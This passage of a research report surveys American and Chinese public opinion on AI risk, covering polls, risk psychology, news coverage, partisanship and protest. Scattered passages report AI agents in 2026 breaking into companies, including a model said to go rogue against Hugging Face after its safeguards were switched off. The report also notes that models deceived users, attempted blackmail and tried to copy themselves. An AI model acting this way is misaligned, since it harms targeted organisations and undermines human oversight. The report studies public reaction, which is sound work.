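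Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI in China, but the results on political questions give a rough idea of how much people might overstate their views. If people overstated their optimism about AI by 25 points, the Ipsos figure would drop from over 85% to about 60%, still well above the American one. Closing the gap would take an overstatement of about 40 points, the most that Carter and colleagues' results imply for support of the Party itself.

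An overstatement that large is unlikely, because calling an AI product useless is much less dangerous than criticising the Party. Worry about jobs also seems safe to admit, since the *People's Daily* writes about it and officials share it. Answers about whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI deserve more suspicion. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and online surveys tend to over-represent three of those four groups.

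### What do people think about loss of control and extinction?

No nationally representative survey shows what people in China think about loss of control or human extinction from AI. The most detailed evidence comes from an unusual group, students at the country's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities on 18–20 April 2024.

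Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. In a 2023 YouGov poll whose wording Corvino and Li followed closely, 44% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But Americans had also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. When the students chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

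In one comparison, the students were more worried than Americans. About half had little or no worry about AI's effects on their daily lives, compared with 72% of American adults whom Rethink Priorities asked the same question in 2023. Students differ from the general public, but this is still a reason not to assume that the Chinese are less worried on every question.

More of the students opposed a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems (43%) than supported one (35%). But 85% said that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Some may have been thinking of privacy or misinformation. Others may have given the answer they thought the government would like, since they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, even though the survey was anonymous. Corvino and Li mention this problem, and point out that Americans also strongly supported regulation. They also warn against applying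 the results to the wider population. The survey was done before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, found a similar pattern in an earlier Chinese survey that Corvino and Li cite. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. But 91% thought every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

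*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides more recent evidence on a related question, whether people accept machines that kill without human control. It uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But respondents were judging power that an army deliberately gives to a machine, and they may feel differently about a system that takes control against its makers' wishes.

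## What makes people worry about AI, and how does the worry spread?

Almost nobody has watched an AI system escape human control, so people's fear of it must come from something other than direct experience. Researchers who studied earlier scares, such as those over nuclear power and toxic waste, found that some hazards frighten people far more than others that do as much harm. People also worry about what affects their own lives, what their friends keep talking about, and what trusted leaders warn them about. These explanations can all be true, but they predict different things about AI.

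### Why do some risks frighten people more than others?

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that two qualities explained much of the difference in the ratings. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and endangers people who get little benefit from it. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new, hard to see and poorly understood even by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both, although experts thought it fairly safe. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation of it.

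Loss of control over AI has almost all of these qualities, while a phone scam using a cloned voice has few of them. Slovic's findings therefore predict that many people will want strict rules against loss of control even if they think it unlikely. That fits American opinion quite well, since far more adults want AI kept under human control than see a high risk of extinction.

Slovic also argued that people treat an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, yet it hardened opposition to nuclear power and led to tougher regulation. If he is right, the AI break-ins of 2026 should have caused far more alarm than the damage alone would explain.

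Dread could also make people avoid thinking about a risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. If they are right, extinction could be the AI risk that a person fears most and is least willing to think about.

### Does using AI calm people down?

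The Annenberg survey found less worry among heavy users of AI. Navigator Research's October poll also found a gap, with 26% of frequent users more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used AI.

But young adults don't fit this pattern. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI monthly. Yet the share of under-30s who were extremely or very worried had risen 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. Young adults are also more likely to be looking for their first job, and fear of unemployment may outweigh any reassurance they get from using AI.

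Worry about work seems to affect people's opinion of AI in general. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. In the Navigator poll, 49% of those who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. Some of the uneasy respondents may be anxious about everything, not just AI.

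If experience drives worry, worry should grow as AI reaches more workplaces, and fastest in occupations where employers cut staff. But it may not turn into political pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues describe focus groups in which people cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Workers who blame themselves for falling behind have little reason to ask politicians to act.

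### How does worry spread from person to person?

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, describes how news of a hazard passes through journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who can each play it up or down. The public reaction can be much larger than the original harm. A serious hazard can also get too little attention if none of these people has a reason to mention it.

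Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) how a public reaction can reinforce itself. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Suppose a mother reads about a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot. She tells two other parents, who know nothing else about the case but can now easily picture it, and they repeat the story. A fourth parent hears it from all three and counts this as three pieces of evidence, though it all comes from one article. A fifth thinks the danger is exaggerated but keeps quiet because she doesn't want to seem careless about children, so the group looks more unanimous than it is.

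The fifth parent is engaging in preference falsification, which here hides calm. In the Chinese surveys, the suspicion was that it hid worry.

On this account, concern about AI should jump after a vivid story rather than track the amount of harm. Online searches provide some evidence of this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. A search is only a sign of interest, but a few families' stories prompted more people to look up regulation than hundreds of experts' warnings of extinction did.

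Cascades depend on people being free to repeat what they hear. Chinese officials can cut a cascade short by having platforms delete posts, or they can let it continue, so the same story could have very different effects in China and the United States.

### What do warnings do to the people who read them?

Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI already does, such as spreading bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening lines on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these texts from real news in the style of the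 *New York Times*. The fourth group read nothing.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study (3,000 people) and by 0.25 in the third (4,800). On a scale from 1 to 10 in the third study, the rise was 0.31, too small to rule out chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. Worry about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but this result was borderline and didn't recur in the third. People generally thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

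So extinction warnings don't seem to make people worry less about other risks. This answers only part of the criticism, because the critics are surely more concerned about lawmakers, and it is harder for a Senate committee to hold hearings on two risks than for a person to worry about both.

Warnings about AI can also change what people want from government, and so can reassurance. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw one of three invented political statements about AI and automation, or none. A pessimistic statement about job losses raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental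 Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation among 2,142 Americans.

Battiston and colleagues then offered participants real petitions on Change.org. Optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign one. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did. Far fewer people may therefore act on AI regulation than say in polls that they support it, although signing a petition at a researcher's request differs from acting on a cause one has chosen.

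A live event had a larger effect on a much smaller group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The study had no comparison group, people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and some may have been reluctant to disappoint Soares, who was the speaker.

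Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, say that messages about extinction are a poor way to get people to act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen on six themes, and asked which was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. The test only ranks messages against each other, so even the worst might still persuade plenty of people. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health.

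*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in China on whether the source of a warning matters. Each of 635 adults from an online panel looked for 40 seconds at an invented post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk and named one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post, and also reported their fear of AI. The published entry contains the raw data and the method but no findings. About 53 people read each of the twelve versions, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between any two only if it was fairly large, around half a standard deviation. It could detect smaller differences between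 visible and invisible risks overall, since about 317 people saw each kind.

We don't know how long these effects last, because the researchers measured them in the same sitting. They may fade quickly. Alan Gerber and colleagues found in 2011 that television advertisements in a Texas election moved voters strongly, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or so. The rise in American worry after ChatGPT's release has lasted three years, but people have been hearing about AI constantly since then, which an experiment with five headlines cannot reproduce.

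### Are people starting to follow their parties?

Few voters have time to judge a new technology for themselves. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people base their opinions mostly on messages from politicians, experts and journalists, and that those who follow politics closely reject messages from the other side. Attentive citizens move furthest towards the shared view when leaders agree. When leaders disagree, attentive citizens split by party, while people who pay little attention move less.

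American leaders have begun to disagree about AI. President Trump has called warnings about it a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reported, while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, has proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Blaze Media. Zaller's theory predicts that committed partisans will move apart first, and they have. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), show the percentage who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

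| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 37 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 52 |

National concern about AI looks flat after 2023 only because Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, each by ten points. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Democratic concern didn't change until Trump returned to office in January 2025, then rose. Republican concern had started to fall earlier, so his support for AI can't explain all of the change.

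YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

Conservatism itself does not seem to make people like AI. An earlier group of studies, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, showed the opposite, as did Pew's figures up to 2024. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. It may also be putting Democrats off AI. In experiments on trade policy, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people became less supportive of an agreement when their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

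AI still divides the parties less than most subjects do. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight issues better than Trump (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight and probably reflects feelings about Trump more than about AI. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

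The parties seem to agree more about the danger than about what to do. In Politico's September poll, 17% of voters in each party thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters wanted to pause development. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found something similar among state legislators. Early AI bills attracted both parties while neither "owned" the subject and the measures were mild. Agreement became harder once legislators proposed tougher rules, lobbying became better organised, and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties.

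Experience with other issues suggests that good arguments may not settle the debate over AI if the parties take sides. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus on issues such as offshore drilling. They varied the strength of the arguments and whether people learned that the parties were sharply divided. When told of a sharp division, people followed their party even if its arguments were weaker, and felt more confident in their resulting opinions. Outside the laboratory, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely in the late 1990s to say that global warming had begun, but by 2008 they were more than 30 points apart.

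Voters don't always follow their party's leader, as COVID-19 vaccination showed. Trump's first administration paid for much of the vaccines' development and he was vaccinated himself, but Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated because many other conservatives publicly questioned the vaccines. Republican leaders are divided over AI too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's attempts to pre-empt state AI laws, as Politico reported in May 2026. Republican voters who worry about AI can therefore, for now, find Republican leaders who share their concern.

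A partisan split would matter for policy even if the national level of worry stayed the same. If the worried half of the country became mostly Democratic, Republican politicians would lose a reason to act, and a federal law would become less likely whenever Republicans held the presidency or either house of Congress.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 change minds?

Some answers to the same question changed after July 2026, as they should have if Slovic was right about accidents with unfamiliar technologies. But the belief that AI endangers humanity barely changed.

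| Question | Earlier (%) | Later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | about the same (Aug 2025) | 62 (Oct 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55 (Mar 2026) | 53 (Sep 2026) |
| Navigator: want more regulation of AI | 60 (Dec 2025) | 66 (Oct 2026) |
| Navigator: AI among top five priorities for the president and Congress | 7 (Dec 2025) | 21 (Oct 2026) |

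If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of four points. The increase in support for regulation is probably real but small, and the increase in priority is far too large to be chance. But the break-ins may not be the only cause, because an election campaign was under way in the months between the polls and arguments over data centres and jobs continued.

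One explanation for the flat results is that most people already believed in the danger. People who thought in 2025 that AI could escape control saw the break-ins as confirmation and gave the same answer again. The remaining 38% had already heard years of warnings and seen plenty of films about killer machines, so one more piece of evidence may not have persuaded them.

The break-ins may instead have changed how much AI matters to people without changing what they believe about it. Navigator's priority question supports this, but the timing suggests that the break-ins weren't the only cause. Most of the rise came after August, although the first break-ins were public by then. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development, and politicians responded. Their warnings may have had more effect than the break-ins, which would fit Zaller's account better than Slovic's.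 The story may also have taken a couple of months to spread, as Kuran and Sunstein would expect, and monthly polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

The polls may also miss changes in opinion. Someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 25% after the break-ins would probably give Reuters/Ipsos the same answer both times. Opposite shifts in the two parties could also hide a change, as they did in Pew's figures.

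The most direct evidence is for greater salience, which could have increased even if belief was high all along. It is still unknown whether people also became more afraid. Pollsters could find out by asking a representative sample for a probability, as Kestin and Soares asked their audience, and asking the same people again after the next incident.

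## What do news media add to public concern?

After the break-ins of July 2026, many more Americans wanted politicians to treat AI as a priority, but hardly any more believed that it endangered humanity. This is roughly what one would expect from research on news coverage, because coverage has more effect on which issues people consider important than on their opinions about those issues.

In a classic study of the 1968 presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they thought the main issues were, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television available there. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking in the news almost perfectly. McCombs and Shaw used the term "agenda setting" for the influence of news coverage on which issues people and officials think important. Their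 study couldn't show whether coverage shaped voters' concerns or followed them, since editors also cover what their audience already cares about.

Journalists also influence what kind of problem an event seems to be by choosing which parts to emphasise. This is called framing, and it differed in coverage of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) described a model that "went rogue" and attacked the company on its own. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) relayed an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which blamed engineers who had switched off safeguards, noticed the model exploiting a weakness and let it continue.

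Both accounts could be accurate, but the obvious remedy is to restrict such models if the model is to blame, and to hold the employer responsible if its engineers are. Townhall, a conservative site, used the second account to criticise calls for more government authority. The account doesn't support that criticism, because careless engineering is at least as good a reason for regulation as a model that ignores instructions.

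The political scientist W. Lance Bennett concluded in 1990 that reporters tend to keep to the range of debate among officials, a habit he called indexing. He had studied how the *New York Times* covered American funding for rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Critical opinions appeared while Congress was fighting the policy and became scarcer when that opposition faded, although most of the public still disapproved in polls. If Bennett is right, public worry alone won't produce much critical coverage of AI. Coverage should include a wider range of views when leaders disagree, as American leaders did about AI in 2026.

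### Can a few articles start a national conversation?

Researchers can rarely randomize what newspapers print, so the effects of coverage are hard to prove. King, Schneer and White (2017) managed to randomize it for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, after years of negotiation with 48 mostly small American outlets.

For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then chose at random which week the articles would run. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. The researchers compared how much people discussed the policy area on Twitter in the two weeks, and repeated this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

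About three extra articles raised the number of posts in the whole policy area by 19% on the first day. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 additional posts, equal to 63% of an ordinary day's discussion or about 10% of a week's. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took, though this may be because people who already agreed spoke up.

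These are large effects for a few small outlets, but AI wasn't among the eleven policy areas. The researchers also chose mostly quiet weeks, when a new subject had little competition. Three more articles would probably matter less for AI, which reporters already mention constantly. A major scoop can do more. Discussion of water quality rose by over 300% in a day after a *New York Times* story on fracking, though the researchers only observed this rise and didn't test it in an experiment.

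Getting people to talk about an issue is different from changing what they want done about it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four experiments with about 15,200 participants in total. They compared the effects of true and fabricated stories on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories had large effects on readers' factual beliefs, such as whether crime was falling, but almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

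The two experiments fit the American polls quite well, but neither tested the effect of years of repeated stories, which might change attitudes slowly. Films and books could also change attitudes. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, but there is little evidence on how films about AI affect their audiences.

### What do reporters write about AI?

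AI was already often in the news before the break-ins. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI throughout January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. Many of these were presumably passing mentions. No comparable count seems to exist for the months after July, so it is unclear whether the break-ins increased coverage of AI or only changed its subject.

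*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find and classify the negative effects of AI described in 31,252 news articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 40% of the articles described at least one. The table shows which risks appeared in the 7,893 American articles that did. An article could mention more than one risk. The last two columns cover the outlets that a media-rating site places furthest to the left and right.

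| Type of risk | All US outlets (%) | Left (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Another 20% of the American articles mentioned safety failures and limitations of AI systems. That category includes both loss of control and chatbots that don't work well, so loss of control must have appeared in fewer than one in five articles.

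Left-wing and right-wing outlets often meant different things by the same risk. On discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. On safety failures, left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems, while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. Republicans were also more worried than Democrats in those years, according to Pew, and the coverage may have contributed to their worry or simply catered to it. The right-wing group had only about 460 articles, and Allaham and colleagues could collect only free articles, so papers with paywalls are probably under-represented.

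Headlines give a more positive impression. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* classified 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative and the rest neutral. A story about a new product can have a positive headline but mention lost jobs in later paragraphs, which many readers never reach.

Reporters covering AI mostly quote people who work in the industry. Tech Policy Press' *interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of those quoted worked for commercial technology companies, while the rest included academics, officials and campaigners. This pattern seems to be an old one. An earlier study of American newspapers, cited in *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, found business sources in 64.7% of articles and scientists in 29.1%.

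Coverage is also uneven among AI companies. Carma, a firm that measures press coverage for corporate clients, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 for its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. It found that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a third of the coverage of AI leaders, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has made warnings about AI part of his public image, received 4%.

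### Are reporters too credulous or too slow?

Some critics of AI journalism say that reporters repeat companies' claims and exaggerate distant dangers, while others say that reporters ignored serious warnings for years.

Evidence that companies set the terms of AI coverage dates back to at least 2018, when Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that the same deference to industry distorted coverage of the July break-in, because reporters accepted an industry account that emphasised the agents' power when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. The Week's *Rogue AI* reports a suspicion that the story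 was a publicity stunt to make OpenAI's products look formidable. This seems unlikely, because OpenAI was admitting to an attack on another company.

Quoting company staff doesn't always produce flattering articles. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that they were generally cautious in tone and emphasised everyday uses over speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. A reporter who also quotes one outside expert may therefore avoid much of this favourable slant.

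There is less evidence that the press exaggerates distant dangers. It may have done so in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when dystopian depictions far outweighed utopian ones, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. But the larger counts of coverage, which end in 2024 or 2025, show that the press wrote mostly about products, jobs and misuse. Coverage may have become more alarming since then.

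The opposite complaint is that the media have neglected AI risks. The journalist Jamie Bartlett wrote in *The Observer* that AI models had deceived users, attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves before the break-in. Few readers would have known about these incidents. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that only a small share of *Wall Street Journal* articles were about AI risks before 2016, although researchers had by then been warning about loss of control for decades. But *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a 2017 study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, that found growing concern about losing control of AI.

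Some of this neglect arises because reporters need an event to cover. A break-in at a named company makes a stronger story than a laboratory test, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments.

The two complaints can also both be right. If reporters follow the industry, they will cover loss of control more when company heads raise it than when independent researchers do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll that July, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with it. A single poll taken afterwards can't show whether the coverage had changed anyone's mind.

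### How does China steer the coverage?

In China, the party-state decides much of what American editors decide for themselves. As part of public-opinion guidance, the Party's propaganda departments and the Cyberspace Administration tell editors which stories to drop, which to play down and when to use only Xinhua's version. These instructions are secret, but the website China Digital Times has published many leaked ones.

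Social media companies do most of the daily censorship in China. They are legally responsible for what users post, so they filter keywords, delete posts and adjust their lists of trending topics. In 2013, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts compared deleted posts with surviving ones and found that censors left up a good deal of criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead people to gather or act together. By that standard, censors would leave up a programmer's complaint that AI will take her job but delete her invitation to other programmers to protest outside the office.

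Investigative journalists in China can still publish some stories, mostly about companies and local officials. A magazine's 2020 article on delivery riders caused a public outcry over the algorithms that rushed them. But censors can withdraw this freedom quickly. They took down *Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary on air pollution, within days of its release. Editors rarely know in advance what they will be allowed to publish, and this uncertainty probably prevents more stories than any instruction does.

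Chinese state media acknowledge the public's anxiety about AI and try to calm it. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a 2026 commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, titled "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". The commentary followed the craze for the AI agent OpenClaw, which it attributed to people's fear of being "left behind". It asked technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do or ignore security risks, and told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will fall behind.

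That message had come partly from the media themselves. A Chinese commentator whom Sheehan quotes complained that Chinese media and short-video platforms kept telling people to learn an AI tool and get a high-paying job. Officials want people to adopt AI quickly without panicking, but it is difficult to encourage quick adoption without causing some panic. A *People's Daily* commentary in March 2026 tried to do so by arguing that AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls", or livelihoods, and recommending lifelong learning, though that advice may not reassure older workers.

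Chinese state media can also change their tone when complaints persist, as they did on robotaxis. They once said that AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, were entering a "golden period". According to ChinaTalk, their coverage shifted to child protection after the Shanghai authorities disciplined one such service, whose bots had produced sexual content harmful to minors. Chinese companies treat such changes as a hint of coming rules, so an editorial in a state newspaper can affect their behaviour before any regulation exists.

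It is less clear that guidance changes what people believe, since optimism about AI fell in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' surveys despite favourable coverage. The American break-ins were a mixed opportunity for Chinese editors. The incidents embarrassed a foreign rival, and The Week reported that Hugging Face had used a free Chinese model to fight off the attack. But a story about AI agents that escape their makers could feed the anxiety that *Science and Technology Daily* wanted to control.

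### Do officials treat the news as public opinion?

News coverage could affect policy even if it never changed a voter's mind, because officials follow the news too. In the 1990s the political scientist Susan Herbst interviewed legislative staff in Illinois and found that many distrusted polls and judged public opinion from news coverage and interest groups instead. Staff who did this would take a month of alarming stories about AI as evidence that the public was alarmed.

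Schiff found that members of Congress tweeted more about AI after the public did, and King and colleagues found that a few articles could make the public tweet more. A senator who uses Twitter to learn what voters think may therefore be partly seeing the effect of what journalists chose to write about that week.

The best evidence that policy can change without public pressure comes from a 1983 study by Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues. They knew in advance that a television programme would expose fraud in home health care, so they questioned members of the public and policymakers before and after the broadcast. Both groups came to see the issue as more important. But the researchers traced the policy changes that followed to collaboration between journalists and congressional staff, not to the shift in public opinion, although to a viewer it would have looked as if Congress had responded to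 public anger.

That was one programme on an obscure subject, and officials may be more careful about an issue as contested as AI. Still, the summer of 2026 looks somewhat similar. Townhall reported that politicians called for tighter regulation immediately after the July break-in, before polls could have shown any effect on voters. The politicians may have been reacting to the coverage or to the break-in itself.

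Chinese officials cannot learn what people fear from competitive elections, so they watch online debate closely. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that an online outcry over robotaxis had made officials take job losses more seriously. He called the effect disproportionate to what had happened. Officials' reliance on online debate also gives the party-state a reason not to censor every complaint, since doing so would remove one of their few ways of finding out what worries people.

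## What have protests and local opposition to data centres achieved?

Opponents of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have blocked or delayed projects across the United States, and in November 2026 they won binding bans in several Ohio communities. Far fewer people protest against the dangers of AI itself, and it is hard to trace any law to their protests. China has no large movement of either kind.

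### Can protests change votes?

Protests tend to be largest where opinion is already changing, so a county with a big rally might have changed how it voted even without the rally. Researchers have therefore looked for things that affect the size of a protest but are unrelated to politics, such as rain.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held more than 500 rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared counties that were equally likely to get rain that day but differed in whether it rained. In the dry counties, about an extra 0.083% of the population attended a rally, and an extra 1.04% of the population voted Republican in the 2010 congressional elections. That is about 12 extra Republican votes for each extra protester.

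The researchers think the rallies mattered mainly because people met there and formed local groups, which recruited their neighbours and raised money. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. But rain may have affected politics in other ways, for instance by making reporters less likely to cover the rallies, so the true effect of each protester could be smaller than estimated. Tea Party supporters also had a major party to vote for, whereas about half of Americans trust neither party on AI.

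Violent protest can turn voters against the protesters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest moved about 1.6 percentage points towards the Democrats, compared with similar counties that had no protest nearby. Counties near violent protests moved 2.2 to 5.4 points away from the Democrats. Wasow also studied the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, using differences in rainfall because rain discourages protest. By this method, the shift away from the Democrats was larger, at 5.6 to 7.9 points, in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain before the murder, or later in the month when few people protested, made no clear difference to the vote, which makes it more likely that the protests caused the shift.

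Wasow's explanation is that peaceful protests drew coverage of civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, while violent protests drew coverage of disorder. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, but fell almost as quickly. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest.

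### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Most disruptive protest today falls between a peaceful march and a riot. Activists who block a road usually make themselves unpopular, but they could still help more moderate groups by making them look reasonable.

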